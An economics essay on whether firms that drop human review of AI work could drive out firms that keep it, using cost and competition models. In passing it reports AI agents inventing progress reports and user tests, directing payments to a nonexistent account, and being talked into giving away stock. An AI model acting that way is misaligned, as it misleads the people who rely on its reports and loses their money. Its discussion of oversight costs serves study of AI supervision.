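A robotaxi company uses AI to drive, while people still decide where to operate and what to charge. Anthropic has tested whether AI can make business decisions too. In Project Vend, which it described in June 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves.

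The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to customers who asked, and told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run its vending business.

The company described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools for tracking costs and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. People still stocked the shelves and had to step in when the agents had trouble with customers. In one case both agents favoured a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out, without being asked, that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away almost all its stock,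 and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic's two accounts cover the shop's performance but not the hours people spent supervising it, so they can't be used to calculate an oversight share. To illustrate the scale, suppose a shop spends $1,700 a month on goods and AI, and someone who costs $40 an hour checks its orders and prices for 15 minutes a day. The checking costs $300 a month, or 15% of total cost, and the elasticity needed is 6.7. If the agent became reliable enough to need only 15 minutes of checking a week, the share would fall to about 2.5% and the elasticity needed would rise to 40.

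The daily check would certainly have been worth its $300 cost in the newsroom, where a single month without it could lose three times that much. But those losses came from people deliberately testing the machine, and ordinary customers might try less hard.

Some AI agents now manage people. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which hired the shop's employees. Their wages are a cost of production labour, since they serve customers and do not check Luna's decisions. Andon Labs remains their legal employer, and any time its other staff spend watching Luna counts as oversight.

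The journalist Evan Ratliff started a software company, HurumoAI, in which every other employee was an AI agent. He wrote in *Wired* in November 2025 that the agents invented progress reports and described user tests that had never happened. After he casually mentioned a company retreat, they exchanged so many messages that they used up $30 of computing credit. They still eventually produced a working prototype.

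In a company that small, the founder's time easily costs more than the AI. If the agents cost $300 a month and the founder spent ten hours checking their work at $50 an hour, oversight would be 63% of the total. But a founder also spends time choosing the product and assigning tasks, which is not oversight.

### Large revenue and few employees

Some companies have large revenues and very few employees, so oversight by their own staff can take only a small share of revenue. The *New York Times* reported in April 2026 that Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, had sales of $401 million in 2025. Its founder used AI for most of the work and employed only his brother. Even if both had done nothing but check AI output, at $1 million each, their time would have cost about 0.5% of sales.

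Medvi is small partly because other firms supply its doctors, pharmacies and shipping. The price Medvi pays for these services covers the doctors who decide whether a patient can have a drug. Some of that payment may be for human sign-off of work that software prepared, a cost that counting Medvi's employees would miss.

Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, reportedly had revenue of about $200 million in 2023 with around 40 employees. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $12 million, or 6% of revenue, and oversight would have taken a smaller share because they spent much of their time building the product. Midjourney doesn't need staff to check each picture because its customers look at several versions and keep one. This checking takes human time, but it isn't part of Midjourney's unit cost, so a rival can't undercut Midjourney by removing it.

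### Who notices that something is wrong?

A translator may spend nearly two hours correcting 1,000 words of machine translation, while Waymo pays for less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride. This difference is the main reason supervising a fleet accounts for perhaps 5–15% of unit cost, while checking every item can account for more than half.

A firm can't always switch from the first arrangement to the second. Waymo's agents can each cover dozens of cars because the software usually detects when it needs help and can stop safely while it waits. An AI system that drafts contracts or keeps accounts may produce a wrong clause or figure without flagging it. If nobody reads the work, the mistake reaches the customer, much as the onion contract would have gone ahead if an employee had not happened to see it.

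This makes Arrow's condition hard to meet whether or not the AI reliably flags its own problems. If it does, firms that keep human oversight can cut it to a few percent of their costs, so an entrant gains little by removing the rest. If it does not, an entrant can avoid a much larger oversight cost, but unreviewed errors cancel more of the saving.

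## What happens as AI gets cheaper?

AI prices change quickly, while an hour of a reviewer's time will cost about as much next year as it does now. If AI gets cheaper and firms keep checking as much as they do today, human oversight will take a growing share of their unit cost. Removing it still may not become a drastic innovation, because a cheaper product also changes how strongly buyers respond to price, and firms have several ways to spend less on checking.

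### How far the oversight share can rise

In the earlier $10 example, the machine costs $2, review $3 and everything else $5, so oversight is 30% of unit cost. If the machine cost halves to $1, the share rises to 33%. If AI becomes free, the share reaches 37.5% and stops there, because the firm still has to pay the $5. The ceiling is

h / (h + o)

Cheaper AI can only slightly raise human review's share of costs in a firm that already spends little on AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools cost $856 per developer per month, compared with an assumed $15,000 for the developer. If AI were free, review would rise from 7–19% of development cost to about 7.5–20%.

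The ceiling is much higher for a firm that sells little besides AI work and its oversight. Tokens make up 20–25% of the variable cost of McKinsey's banking agent, and oversight makes up nearly all the rest. If tokens were free, oversight would make up over 90% of that cost.

### Why a larger share can miss the threshold

Suppose again that buyers take 150 − P units at price P, and that the overseen firms' unit cost of 100 consists of 30 for the machine, 60 for review and 10 for everything else. An entrant without review has a unit cost of 40. It saves 60 per unit, which is more than the 50 needed for its innovation to be drastic.

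Now the machine cost halves to 15 for every firm. The overseen firms' unit cost falls to 85, and review's share of it rises from 60% to 71%. With straight-line demand, removing review is a drastic innovation only if it saves the entrant at least the gap between the overseen firms' unit cost and 150, the price at which the last buyer drops out. That gap has grown from 50 to 65, but the entrant still saves only 60. Its monopoly price is 87.50, which the overseen firms can undercut, so the innovation is no longer drastic.

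The opposite happens if the market elasticity is 1.5 at every price. Oversight then has to make up at least 67% of unit cost for its removal to be a drastic innovation. The same fall in machine cost raises oversight's share from 60% to 71%, so the entrant goes from missing the threshold to meeting it.

| Machine cost | Overseen firms' unit cost | Oversight share | Entrant's monopoly price, straight-line demand | Entrant's monopoly price, constant elasticity of 1.5 |
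|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 60% | 95 (drastic) | 120 (not drastic) |
| 20 | 90 | 67% | 90 (just drastic) | 90 (just drastic) |
| 15 | 85 | 71% | 87.50 (not drastic) | 75 (drastic) |
| 0 | 70 | 86% | 80 (not drastic) | 30 (drastic) |

The results differ because cutting the price a little below the overseen firms' unit cost raises the entrant's profit when that cost is 100 and lowers it when that cost is 85. With straight-line demand, a price cut of 1 always sells one more unit, which earns a margin of about 60. The entrant also loses 1 on every unit it already sells, for a total loss of 50 at a price of 100 and 65 at a price of 85.

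With a constant elasticity of 1.5, a price cut of 1 increases sales by 1.5% at a price of 100 and by almost 1.8% at a price of 85. At either price, the cut costs the entrant 100 for every 100 units it already sells. The extra sales add about 90 in profit at a price of 100 and about 106 at a price of 85.

Cheaper AI doesn't change how much money a firm saves by dropping review, but it can raise or lower the saving required to reach the threshold, which is unit cost divided by elasticity (c/η). If unit cost falls by a larger percentage than elasticity, the required saving shrinks and the threshold is easier to reach. In the straight-line example, unit cost fell by 15% but elasticity fell by about 35%, from 2 to 1.3, so the threshold became harder to reach.

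Real demand could have either shape. In the Cairo experiment, Uber use roughly doubled each time the fare fell by another 25% of its original level. If sales double whenever the price falls by the same amount of money, the required saving is the same at every price, so demand in Cairo was close to the dividing line between the two shapes.

Hidden demand can also disappear as AI gets cheaper. In the contract review example, 100 companies would pay up to 200 and 1,000 small traders up to 60, while overseen firms charged 100. Suppose computing accounts for 45 of that 100 and human review for 55. An entrant without human review has a unit cost of 45 and earns most by charging 60. That is below the overseen firms' unit cost, so its innovation is drastic. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the overseen firms' unit cost falls to 59.50, and they can serve the traders themselves. The entrant's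 monopoly price is still 60, which they can now undercut, so its innovation is no longer drastic, even though human review has risen to 92% of their unit cost.

### Have AI prices really fallen?

AI prices have fallen quickly for a firm that keeps buying the same quality. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year.

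Yet the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3–18 a year over the same period. Newer models are often larger and write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of an answer may not fall even when the price per token does.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in token prices, using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of model capability estimated from test scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models barely changed, and half of the decline came in two months when new models went on sale. There was no clear fall between January and July 2026.

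The two estimates measure different things, over periods that only partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's index also measures the price per token, which matters less to a firm than the price of a finished task.

Zhu's data show no clear trend in the price of a finished task. This is weak evidence that the price held steady, because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, which he applied to earlier months. He cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

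*Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on analogue circuits, suggests how both trends can hold at once. On questions that both older and recent models answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents, and it fell because cheaper models could now answer questions that once needed expensive ones. For any given question, correct answers became more expensive, because their length grew faster than token prices fell. The cost of reaching a given overall score still fell sharply.

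Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example of models needing fewer tokens for the same result. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three.

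Price lists can also mislead a firm about which model is cheaper. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites 336 comparisons of models on particular tasks, and in about a third of them the model with the lower listed price cost more to use.

A firm's machine cost therefore depends heavily on whether it buys the same quality more cheaply or moves to better models. McKinsey reports that companies' spending on AI is rising steeply even as token prices fall, and that in July 2026 a leading model cost about 25 times as much per token as an earlier lightweight one. Here is what a year of each trend would do to the $10 unit, if the whole $2 machine cost followed it and nothing else changed:

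| Change in machine cost | New machine cost | Unit cost | Oversight share | Market elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls tenfold | $0.20 | $8.20 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Falls fivefold | $0.40 | $8.40 | 36% | 2.8 |
| Falls by 40% | $1.20 | $9.20 | 33% | 3.1 |
| Stays the same | $2.00 | $10.00 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Triples | $6.00 | $14.00 | 21% | 4.7 |

The disagreement over how fast prices are falling matters little, because the oversight share is already close to its ceiling of 37.5%. The share could even fall at a firm that keeps moving to the most capable models. The firm would presumably pay the higher price because those models do better work, which may need less checking.

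### A model of cheap AI and expensive checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that checking will stay expensive because it depends on human time and experience. Their model arranges tasks on a scale from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K is the amount of effective computing power. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the human wage, w. The cost of verifying the result is

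c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the verifier's stock of experience. Firms verify a task only if verifying it costs less than B, the most they are willing to pay.

Computing power appears only in the first formula. Suppose firms can afford to verify 60% of tasks, and these are no easier or harder to automate than the rest. If there is enough computing power to automate half of all tasks, AI does 30% of tasks with affordable checking and 20% without. If computing power doubles, AI does every task, 60% with affordable checking and 40% without. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the unchecked group the "Runaway Risk Zone".

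Leaving these tasks unchecked is privately rational by the earlier break-even test, when review costs a firm more than the losses it would prevent.

In the model, checking can also become more expensive because people gain experience by doing routine work, which AI takes away. If the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice halves, their experience eventually halves too, which doubles the cost of checking at a given wage.

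But Catalini, Hui and Wu also suggest that experts' pay may rise faster than their experience. In that version of the formula, less experienced verifiers cost less per task, so a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. The cost of checking could still rise if experts became so scarce that pay went up at every level of experience.

The model's verification cost also includes more than a firm's spending on reviewers. An analyst might check an investment proposal in an hour, but nobody will know for seven years whether it was good. The model multiplies the analyst's wage by the full seven years because the analyst remains responsible throughout. The firm pays for one hour, perhaps with a premium for taking responsibility, and only that spending counts towards an entrant's saving. A task can therefore be unaffordable to verify in the model and still have a small oversight share.

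The core of the model predicts which tasks firms will leave unchecked. It has no demand curve, so it does not predict whether an entrant that leaves them unchecked could ignore the prices of firms that still check.

### Checking less of the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves expect verifiers to turn to sampling as AI output grows. A firm would have good reason to, since its spending on review should depend on how often the AI is wrong. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who looks only at drafts that seem risky enough. Each minute of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, which gives a simple rule. Let θ be the cost of a minute of review, K the loss from an error that gets through, and κ the rate at which review reduces risk. A draft is worth checking only if its chance of containing an error is above

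θ / (κ × K)

Suppose a minute of review costs $1, a missed error costs $100, and κ is 0.5, so each minute removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The cut-off is then 2%, so a draft with a 2% or lower chance of an error should get no review. A draft with a 5% chance should get 1.8 minutes, and one with a 10% chance should get 3.2 minutes.

More reliable AI can therefore reduce review cost even if reviewers' pay stays the same. If the AI instead produces more drafts than reviewers can handle, their time becomes more valuable and the cut-off rises. If their time were worth $2 a minute, the cut-off would be 4%, and the draft with a 10% chance of an error would get only 1.8 minutes of review. The rule assumes that reviewers can tell which drafts are risky.

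The entrant gains from more reliable AI only if its rivals keep reviewing as before. In the $10 example, a fall in the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the entrant's net saving from $1.80 to $2.88 per unit, because its rivals would still be paying $3 per unit for review that prevents 12 cents in losses.

Selective review still needs enough human checking to show where the AI can be trusted. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a system that lets software decide cases alone only after human audits have supplied enough recent evidence. In one dataset, people reviewed 23% of all cases when they audited 10% of the automated ones. Auditing only 5% raised that share to 27%, because the system had less evidence and sent more cases to people. In two other datasets, people reviewed nearly every case when audit rates were low. The lowest shares they reviewed in those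 datasets were 28% and 40%.

If a firm that now checks every unit could cut review to 23–40% of units, the oversight cost in the example would fall from $3 to $0.70–1.20 per unit. Oversight would then be 9–15% of unit cost, and dropping it would be drastic only if the elasticity of demand were at least about 7–11.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses the AI's confidence scores to choose cases for review. The method can limit the share of errors that escape review to a chosen level, such as 10%, even if the scores are poor. This guarantee assumes the auditor is always right. If auditors see 90% of the errors but catch only 60% of those they see, 46% of all errors still reach customers.

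Reviewing a random sample costs even less, but it mainly shows a firm that it has a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand AI-produced research. If a quarter of the work would fail such a check, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, reaching that chance takes 228 audits if 2% of the work would fail and about 2,300 if 0.2% would.

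These numbers don't depend on how much the firm produces. At $3 each, 2,300 audits cost $6,900, or about 7 cents per unit for a firm that sells 100,000 units. But nearly all of the firm's errors would still reach customers, so it would lose almost as much to errors as an entrant that checked nothing.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends several independent tests and a review by the code's owner for a risky software change, and much less checking for an edit to documentation. It warns that having a person read every line would limit AI's output to what people can read. Meta already automates the review of low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues report that the average change there roughly doubled in length within a year while developers submitted 51% more changes per month, which together imply about three times as much code per developer.

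### When AI does the checking

A firm can also use AI to review AI. A firm whose only reviewers are machines has no human oversight as defined here, and the cost of those reviewers is part of m. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, the cost of AI review falls towards zero as computing power grows.

Current AI review isn't always cheap. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average cost of $15–25 per review, compared with the earlier estimates of $25 and $68 for a human review. In another part of his experiment, Lijo had a cheap model draft 20 financial briefs and an AI reviewer check them. No wrong figures got through, but the process cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone, which did equally well.

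Checking can also use far more computing power than the work itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measured one run of a system that improves its own AI agent. Proposing and assessing an improvement took about 15,000 tokens, while testing the result took about 45 million.

Other methods cost much less than expert review. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses AI to choose the best of several attempts at a long task, which costs $1.44 per task with one model and $3.92 with a more expensive one. Expert review in GDPval cost $86 per task, though the tasks were different. All these machine costs should also fall if the same level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper.

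Lower prices won't remove the risk that an AI reviewer makes the same mistake as the AI that did the work when both are the same kind of model. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that a firm could then appear to verify more of its work while its real error rate gets worse. *VeriHarness* found cases in which all ten attempts at a task contained the same false claim and the AI checker accepted it.

To find out how often this happens, a firm needs answers it knows are correct. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) studied how many such answers a team must buy to choose well between AI reviewers. On general-knowledge questions, choosing a reviewer by testing the models on actual review work was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than choosing the model that scored best on its own. It made no difference on numerical reports. People may have to supply some of the correct answers, but the cost doesn't have to grow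 with every unit the firm sells.

AI reviewers can help both the entrant and the overseen firms. In the $10 example, the entrant loses $1.20 per unit to errors that human reviewers would have caught. If an AI reviewer costs 20 cents per unit and catches half of those errors, the entrant's unit cost falls from $8.20 to $7.80, and the elasticity needed falls from 5.6 to 4.5.

The overseen firms could use the same AI reviewer to choose which units people read. If this cuts their human review cost from $3 to $1 per unit and they still catch as many errors, their unit cost is $8.20. The entrant's cost advantage then shrinks to 40 cents per unit, and its innovation is drastic only if the elasticity of demand is about 20 or higher.

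## Can a saving below the threshold still drive out overseen firms?

A cost advantage of 40 cents is far too small for the entrant in that example to price as a monopolist, but it might still be enough to take every customer from the overseen firms. Arrow's condition determines only whether an entrant can ignore the overseen firms when it sets its price. Whether those firms survive depends on other things, such as how firms compete and how many entrants drop oversight.

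### When firms compete on price

In Bertrand competition, all firms sell the same product, each sets a price, and each can supply everyone who accepts it. Kartik gives the standard result that the firm with the lowest unit cost serves the whole market at a price equal to the next-lowest unit cost. Dugar and Mitra (2009), in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, point out that the theory predicts this for a cost gap of any size.

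In the running example, buyers take 150 − P units at price P, and the overseen firms have a unit cost of 100. An entrant takes all 50 units of sales whether its unit cost is 99 or 90. The larger saving only raises its profit, from about 50 to about 500. The price starts to fall below 100 only when the saving passes 50, which is Arrow's threshold, but the overseen firms lose all their customers at much smaller savings.

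As before, the overseen firms hold the price down to 100 only if they can return as soon as it rises. In the equilibrium that Demuynck and colleagues describe, the high-cost firm makes no sales, but it varies its price unpredictably above its own cost, so a low-cost firm that charged more than that cost would risk losing the market. In practice, a firm without customers can't keep its reviewers for long. If it has to recruit and train new ones before it can sell again, an entrant can probably charge somewhat more than 100 before any overseen firm finds it worthwhile to return.

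### When firms compete on quantity

In many industries, a firm has to decide in advance how much it can supply. A taxi company, for example, has to buy its cars before it can offer rides. The price then settles at the level where buyers will take the total that all the firms supply. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Suppose one overseen firm with a unit cost of 100 faces one entrant with a unit cost of 90. When each firm chooses its best output given the other's, they produce:

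Overseen firm: (150 − 2 × 100 + 90) / 3 = 13.3

Entrant: (150 − 2 × 90 + 100) / 3 = 23.3

Total output is 36.7 and the price is about 113. The overseen firm keeps 36% of sales and earns 178. It survives because the entrant limits its output to avoid lowering the price on all 23 units it already sells.

Most of the overseen firm's loss comes from having a competitor at all. Without one, it would charge 125 and earn a profit of 625. If a newcomer kept human oversight, and therefore had the same unit cost of 100, the overseen firm's profit would fall to 278. If the newcomer had no oversight, that profit would fall by only another 100, to 178.

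With a single entrant and quantity competition, the overseen firm stops selling when the entrant's unit cost falls to 50, the same cost at which the innovation becomes drastic. Arrow's threshold therefore determines whether the overseen firm survives in this case.

Zanchettin (2003), in *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs*, found that the more efficient of two firms earns more under price competition than under quantity competition if the cost gap is large enough or the products are similar enough. In the running example, the entrant earns more under price competition if its saving exceeds 12.5. With a saving of 10, it earns 544 when the firms compete on quantity and 500 when they compete on price. With a saving of 20, it earns 900 under quantity competition and 1,000 under price competition.

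The quantity model may also overstate the overseen firm's chances of survival. Economists often defend the model by showing that firms with identical costs reach the same result if they first build capacity and then compete on price. *Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly with unit cost asymmetry* (Kovenock and Deneckere, 1996) shows that this equivalence can fail when costs differ, because the low-cost firm has more reason to price its rival out of the market than the quantity model assumes.

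### How many entrants does it take?

A single entrant limits its output because selling more would lower the price it gets on everything it sells. If several entrants share the market, each sells less and so loses less from a lower price, and together they push the price lower than one would. Sen and Tauman call an innovation k-drastic if all other firms leave the market once k firms use it, but all firms stay if fewer than k do. An innovation that is drastic in Arrow's sense is 1-drastic.

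Suppose the price is 100 and five entrants, each saving 10 per unit, supply the whole market equally. With a market elasticity of 2, a 1% lower price would sell 2 more units for every 100. An entrant that expands enough to lower the price by 1% gains 20 from the extra sales, but it also loses 20, because it earns 1 less on each of the 20 units it already sells. A single entrant serving the whole market would gain the same 20 but lose 100.

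Sen and Tauman's proof follows the same steps as the proof for a single firm, with a different marginal revenue. If k entrants share the market equally at price p, the marginal revenue of each is

Hk(p) = p × (1 − 1/(k × η(p)))

The resulting price is at or below c, so that overseen firms sell nothing, exactly when ε ≥ c / (k × η). If the entrants save the whole oversight share, the condition becomes

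k ≥ 1 / (s × η)

A 10% saving with an elasticity of 2 needs five entrants, and a 5% saving needs ten. The number of overseen firms doesn't appear in the formula. If there are ten of them in the running example, each with a unit cost of 100, their position worsens as more entrants with a unit cost of 90 arrive:

| Entrants | Price | Overseen firms' share of sales | Profit of each overseen firm |
|---|---|---|---|
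| 0 | 104.5 | 100% | 20.7 |
| 1 | 103.3 | 71% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 102.3 | 48% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 101.4 | 29% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 100.7 | 14% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 0% | 0 |

The price falls by less than 5% over the whole table, yet the overseen firms lose all their customers.

Here is the number of entrants needed for other savings and elasticities:

| Oversight share | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 4 |
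|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No saving can be drastic for a single entrant if the elasticity of demand is below 1, as Castillo's estimates suggest it was for ride-hailing in Houston. Several entrants together can still drive out overseen firms in such a market, but more entrants are needed when demand is less elastic.

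In the earlier example of a $10 unit with $3 of review, losses from unreviewed errors cut the saving from $3 to $1.80, or 18% of unit cost. At an elasticity of 2, three entrants would then be needed to drive out the overseen firms, compared with two if errors cost nothing.

### Why the number of entrants matters for oversight

Sen and Tauman find that an inventor who charges royalties for a non-drastic method does best by licensing every firm, often at a royalty equal to the whole saving, so no firm has to leave the market. A firm that drops its reviewers pays no royalty and keeps the whole saving, and any newcomer with access to the same AI can do the same. The test for a single entrant is therefore stricter than the claim that competition will remove oversight requires. A 10% saving may never let one firm charge a monopoly price, but half a dozen firms with that saving may drive out all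 the others. The formula gives the same result whether these firms are newcomers or existing firms that have dismissed their reviewers.

Some markets have room for more entrants than others. Sandrini (2020), in *Innovation, Competition, and Incomplete Adoption of a Superior Technology*, concludes that even a tiny innovation can have drastic effects if competition is intense, while costly innovations are unlikely to change the structure of a concentrated industry. Remote assistance makes up perhaps 5–15% of the cost of a robotaxi ride. At an elasticity of 2, it would take four to ten rivals without remote assistance in the same city to drive out the companies that keep it, and few cities are likely to have that many fleets. A translation agency needs much less capital than a robotaxi company. If post-editing is 39–66% of an agency's cost and the elasticity is 1, two or three agencies that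 skip post-editing could drive out those that keep it, as long as clients regard unedited translations as the same product.

Displacement by several entrants is also easier to reverse than displacement by one firm with a drastic innovation. Suppose five entrants have driven out the overseen firms, and two of the entrants then merge. With four entrants left, the price would rise to 102, and human-checked production at a unit cost of 100 would be profitable again. With ten entrants, the price would be about 95.5, and the overseen firms would stay out even after several mergers.

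### Fixed costs and the room to cut prices

Fixed costs, such as compliance staff salaries, also reduce the number of entrants needed to drive out the overseen firms. Suppose each of the ten overseen firms has fixed costs of 10. With one entrant, each earns 11.1 before fixed costs, so all ten can stay. With two, each would earn only 5.3, so four leave, and the slightly higher price lets the other six cover their fixed costs. With three entrants, only two overseen firms survive, and with four, none do.

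With four entrants and no overseen firms, the price is 102. That is above the overseen firms' unit cost, but no overseen firm returns, because it would earn less than 3 before paying the fixed cost of 10. Fixed costs therefore also give the entrants some freedom to raise prices once the overseen firms have left.

A fall in demand can have the same effect as another entrant. In the market with one firm of each kind, suppose a recession lowers the highest price anyone will pay from 150 to 130. The entrant's profit falls by about half, from 544 to 278, while the overseen firm's profit falls by three-quarters, from 178 to 44. If the overseen firm has fixed costs of 100, it can cover them before the recession but not during it, so it closes even though the saving from dropping oversight hasn't changed.

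An overseen firm with a large profit margin can defend itself by cutting its price. A firm that was the only seller and charged 125 could match an entrant's price down to 100 and still cover its unit cost. If it had fixed costs of 200, it would need a price of at least 104.4 to break even, even if it kept every customer. At any lower price, it would have to draw on its reserves or on profits from other products. An entrant with a unit cost of 90 can charge 99 indefinitely if its fixed costs are low enough.

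A high margin therefore suggests that an overseen firm can afford a price war for some time, but it doesn't make up for a permanent difference in unit cost.

### Buyers who want reviewed work

All of this assumes that buyers do not care whether a person has checked the work. Suppose instead that each buyer needs one unit and the value buyers place on human review is spread evenly from 0 to 40. The overseen firms charge 100. If competition among entrants lowers their price to 90, the 75% of buyers who value review at more than 10 stay with the overseen firms.

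A single entrant would win even fewer buyers. It would profit most by charging 95, which gives it a margin of 5 and attracts only the 12.5% of buyers who value review at less than 5. But if dropping oversight saved 40, competing entrants could charge 60 and win nearly all buyers.

A small saving is therefore a much weaker threat to overseen firms where buyers value review. These firms could end up as the higher-priced part of a divided market, as in the cases Moresi and Schwartz analysed.

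Overseen firms need more than a handful of loyal customers to keep a substantial part of the market. *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers* describes research by David Myatt and David Ronayne on price competition between firms that each have a small group of customers who will not switch. As these groups shrink towards nothing, the lowest-cost firm serves everyone at a price equal to the second-lowest unit cost. A firm that sells only to loyal customers must also spread its fixed costs over fewer sales.

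Buyers also need to be able to tell whether a person checked the work. A patient may know that a doctor signed a prescription, but a company that buys bookkeeping sees only the finished accounts. If an entrant can claim to review its work and nobody can prove otherwise, buyers have little reason to pay an honest firm more. Professional licences and outside audits could help overseen firms show that their work is reviewed, although audits would add to their costs.

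### Entrants that cannot serve everyone

In the price model, the entrant takes the whole market at once because it can supply any quantity. If it can supply only 30 units, it sells them for just under 100, and the overseen firms sell the other 20 at 100. The entrant has no reason to charge less, because it is already selling everything it can make.

The firm without oversight has a reason to grow, because each additional unit brings in a margin of nearly 10. It will expand as long as the extra capacity costs less than that per unit, so capacity limits mostly delay the overseen firms' loss of customers.

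The delay could be years for a robotaxi company, which has to buy more vehicles and find depots for them. A company that sells AI-drafted contracts can rent more computing power within days, so its growth is more likely to depend on how quickly it can persuade customers to try its contracts.

### How long do high-cost firms survive?

Firms with very different costs often sell the same product for long periods, although the price model predicts that competition would prevent this. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. If both pay the same for their inputs, the more productive factory's unit cost is 48% lower. Oversight would have to make up 48% of an overseen firm's cost for an unsupervised entrant to have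 the same advantage. In China and India, the productivity ratio is above 5.

Part of the explanation is that the most productive firms can't expand without limit. Haltiwanger and Wolf list several possible reasons, including the cost of adjusting a workforce or opening a plant, and profits that grow more slowly than sales as a firm expands. Some of the measured gap may also reflect differences in prices rather than in costs. Most of these studies measure output by revenue, so a factory that can charge more looks more productive.

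Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) avoided that problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* by counting physical output. They used 17,669 observations from five censuses of American plants that made any of eleven nearly uniform products, including concrete, white bread, sugar and cardboard boxes. About 20% of plants closed or stopped making the product within five years.

Costs made surprisingly little difference to which plants exited. A plant whose physical productivity was one standard deviation higher was only 1.0–1.6 percentage points less likely to exit, even though one standard deviation was more than 20 log points, or a unit cost at least 18% lower. A plant with demand one standard deviation stronger was 5 percentage points less likely to exit. If overseen firms were like these plants, customer loyalty would affect their survival considerably more than an oversight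 share of 18%.

Customers also responded less to price than the price model assumes. Foster and colleagues estimated that a concrete plant faced an elasticity of 5.9, the highest of the eleven products. At that elasticity, a plant that cuts its price by 10% nearly doubles its sales but doesn't come close to taking the whole market unless it was already very large.

New plants were more efficient than established ones and charged prices that were more than 5% lower on average, weighted by plant size. Yet Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, reports that new plants sell only a fraction of what established competitors do, and that the gap closes slowly. They appear to catch up mainly by investing in a customer base. An unsupervised entrant would probably have to do the same, and might find it harder if customers worried about unreviewed work.

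These results may make overseen firms look safer than they are. Concrete, bread and ice are expensive to transport, so most shipments travel less than 100 miles and distant rivals are no threat, but many AI services have no transport costs. Syverson found that low productivity is harder to sustain where buyers can switch easily. Across 443 American manufacturing industries, those with more interchangeable products had smaller productivity gaps. Concrete markets with more construction per area, and so more plants close together, had fewer very inefficient plants.

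Cost gaps between factories also fade. Syverson's survey reports that 60–80% of a plant's productivity difference carries over from one year to the next. At that rate, 8–33% of the gap is left after five years. A firm that always reviews its AI's work has a lasting cost disadvantage, which should be more dangerous than a temporary one of the same size. Foster and colleagues suggest that demand affects survival more than productivity does partly because differences in demand last longer.

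The most important limitation is that the exit figures compare plants in the same market at the same time. They show what happens to a plant with high costs when the market price is largely given, but they can't show what would happen if most of its rivals cut their costs by 18% within a few years, which would lower the price for everyone. The k-drastic formula describes that second situation.

Environmental regulation is a closer comparison, because it raises costs for some producers but not for their competitors. Syverson describes his research with Michael Greenstone and John List on the American Clean Air Act, which required plants in heavily polluting industries to cut emissions if their county failed to meet air-quality limits. Plants in the same industries elsewhere did not have to. Using nearly 1.2 million observations from 1972 to 1993, they found that the rules reduced productivity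 at surviving plants by 4.8%. An oversight share of 4.8% would put a firm at the same disadvantage, and many plants evidently stayed in business with it. The figure does not measure how many closed, since it covers only survivors.

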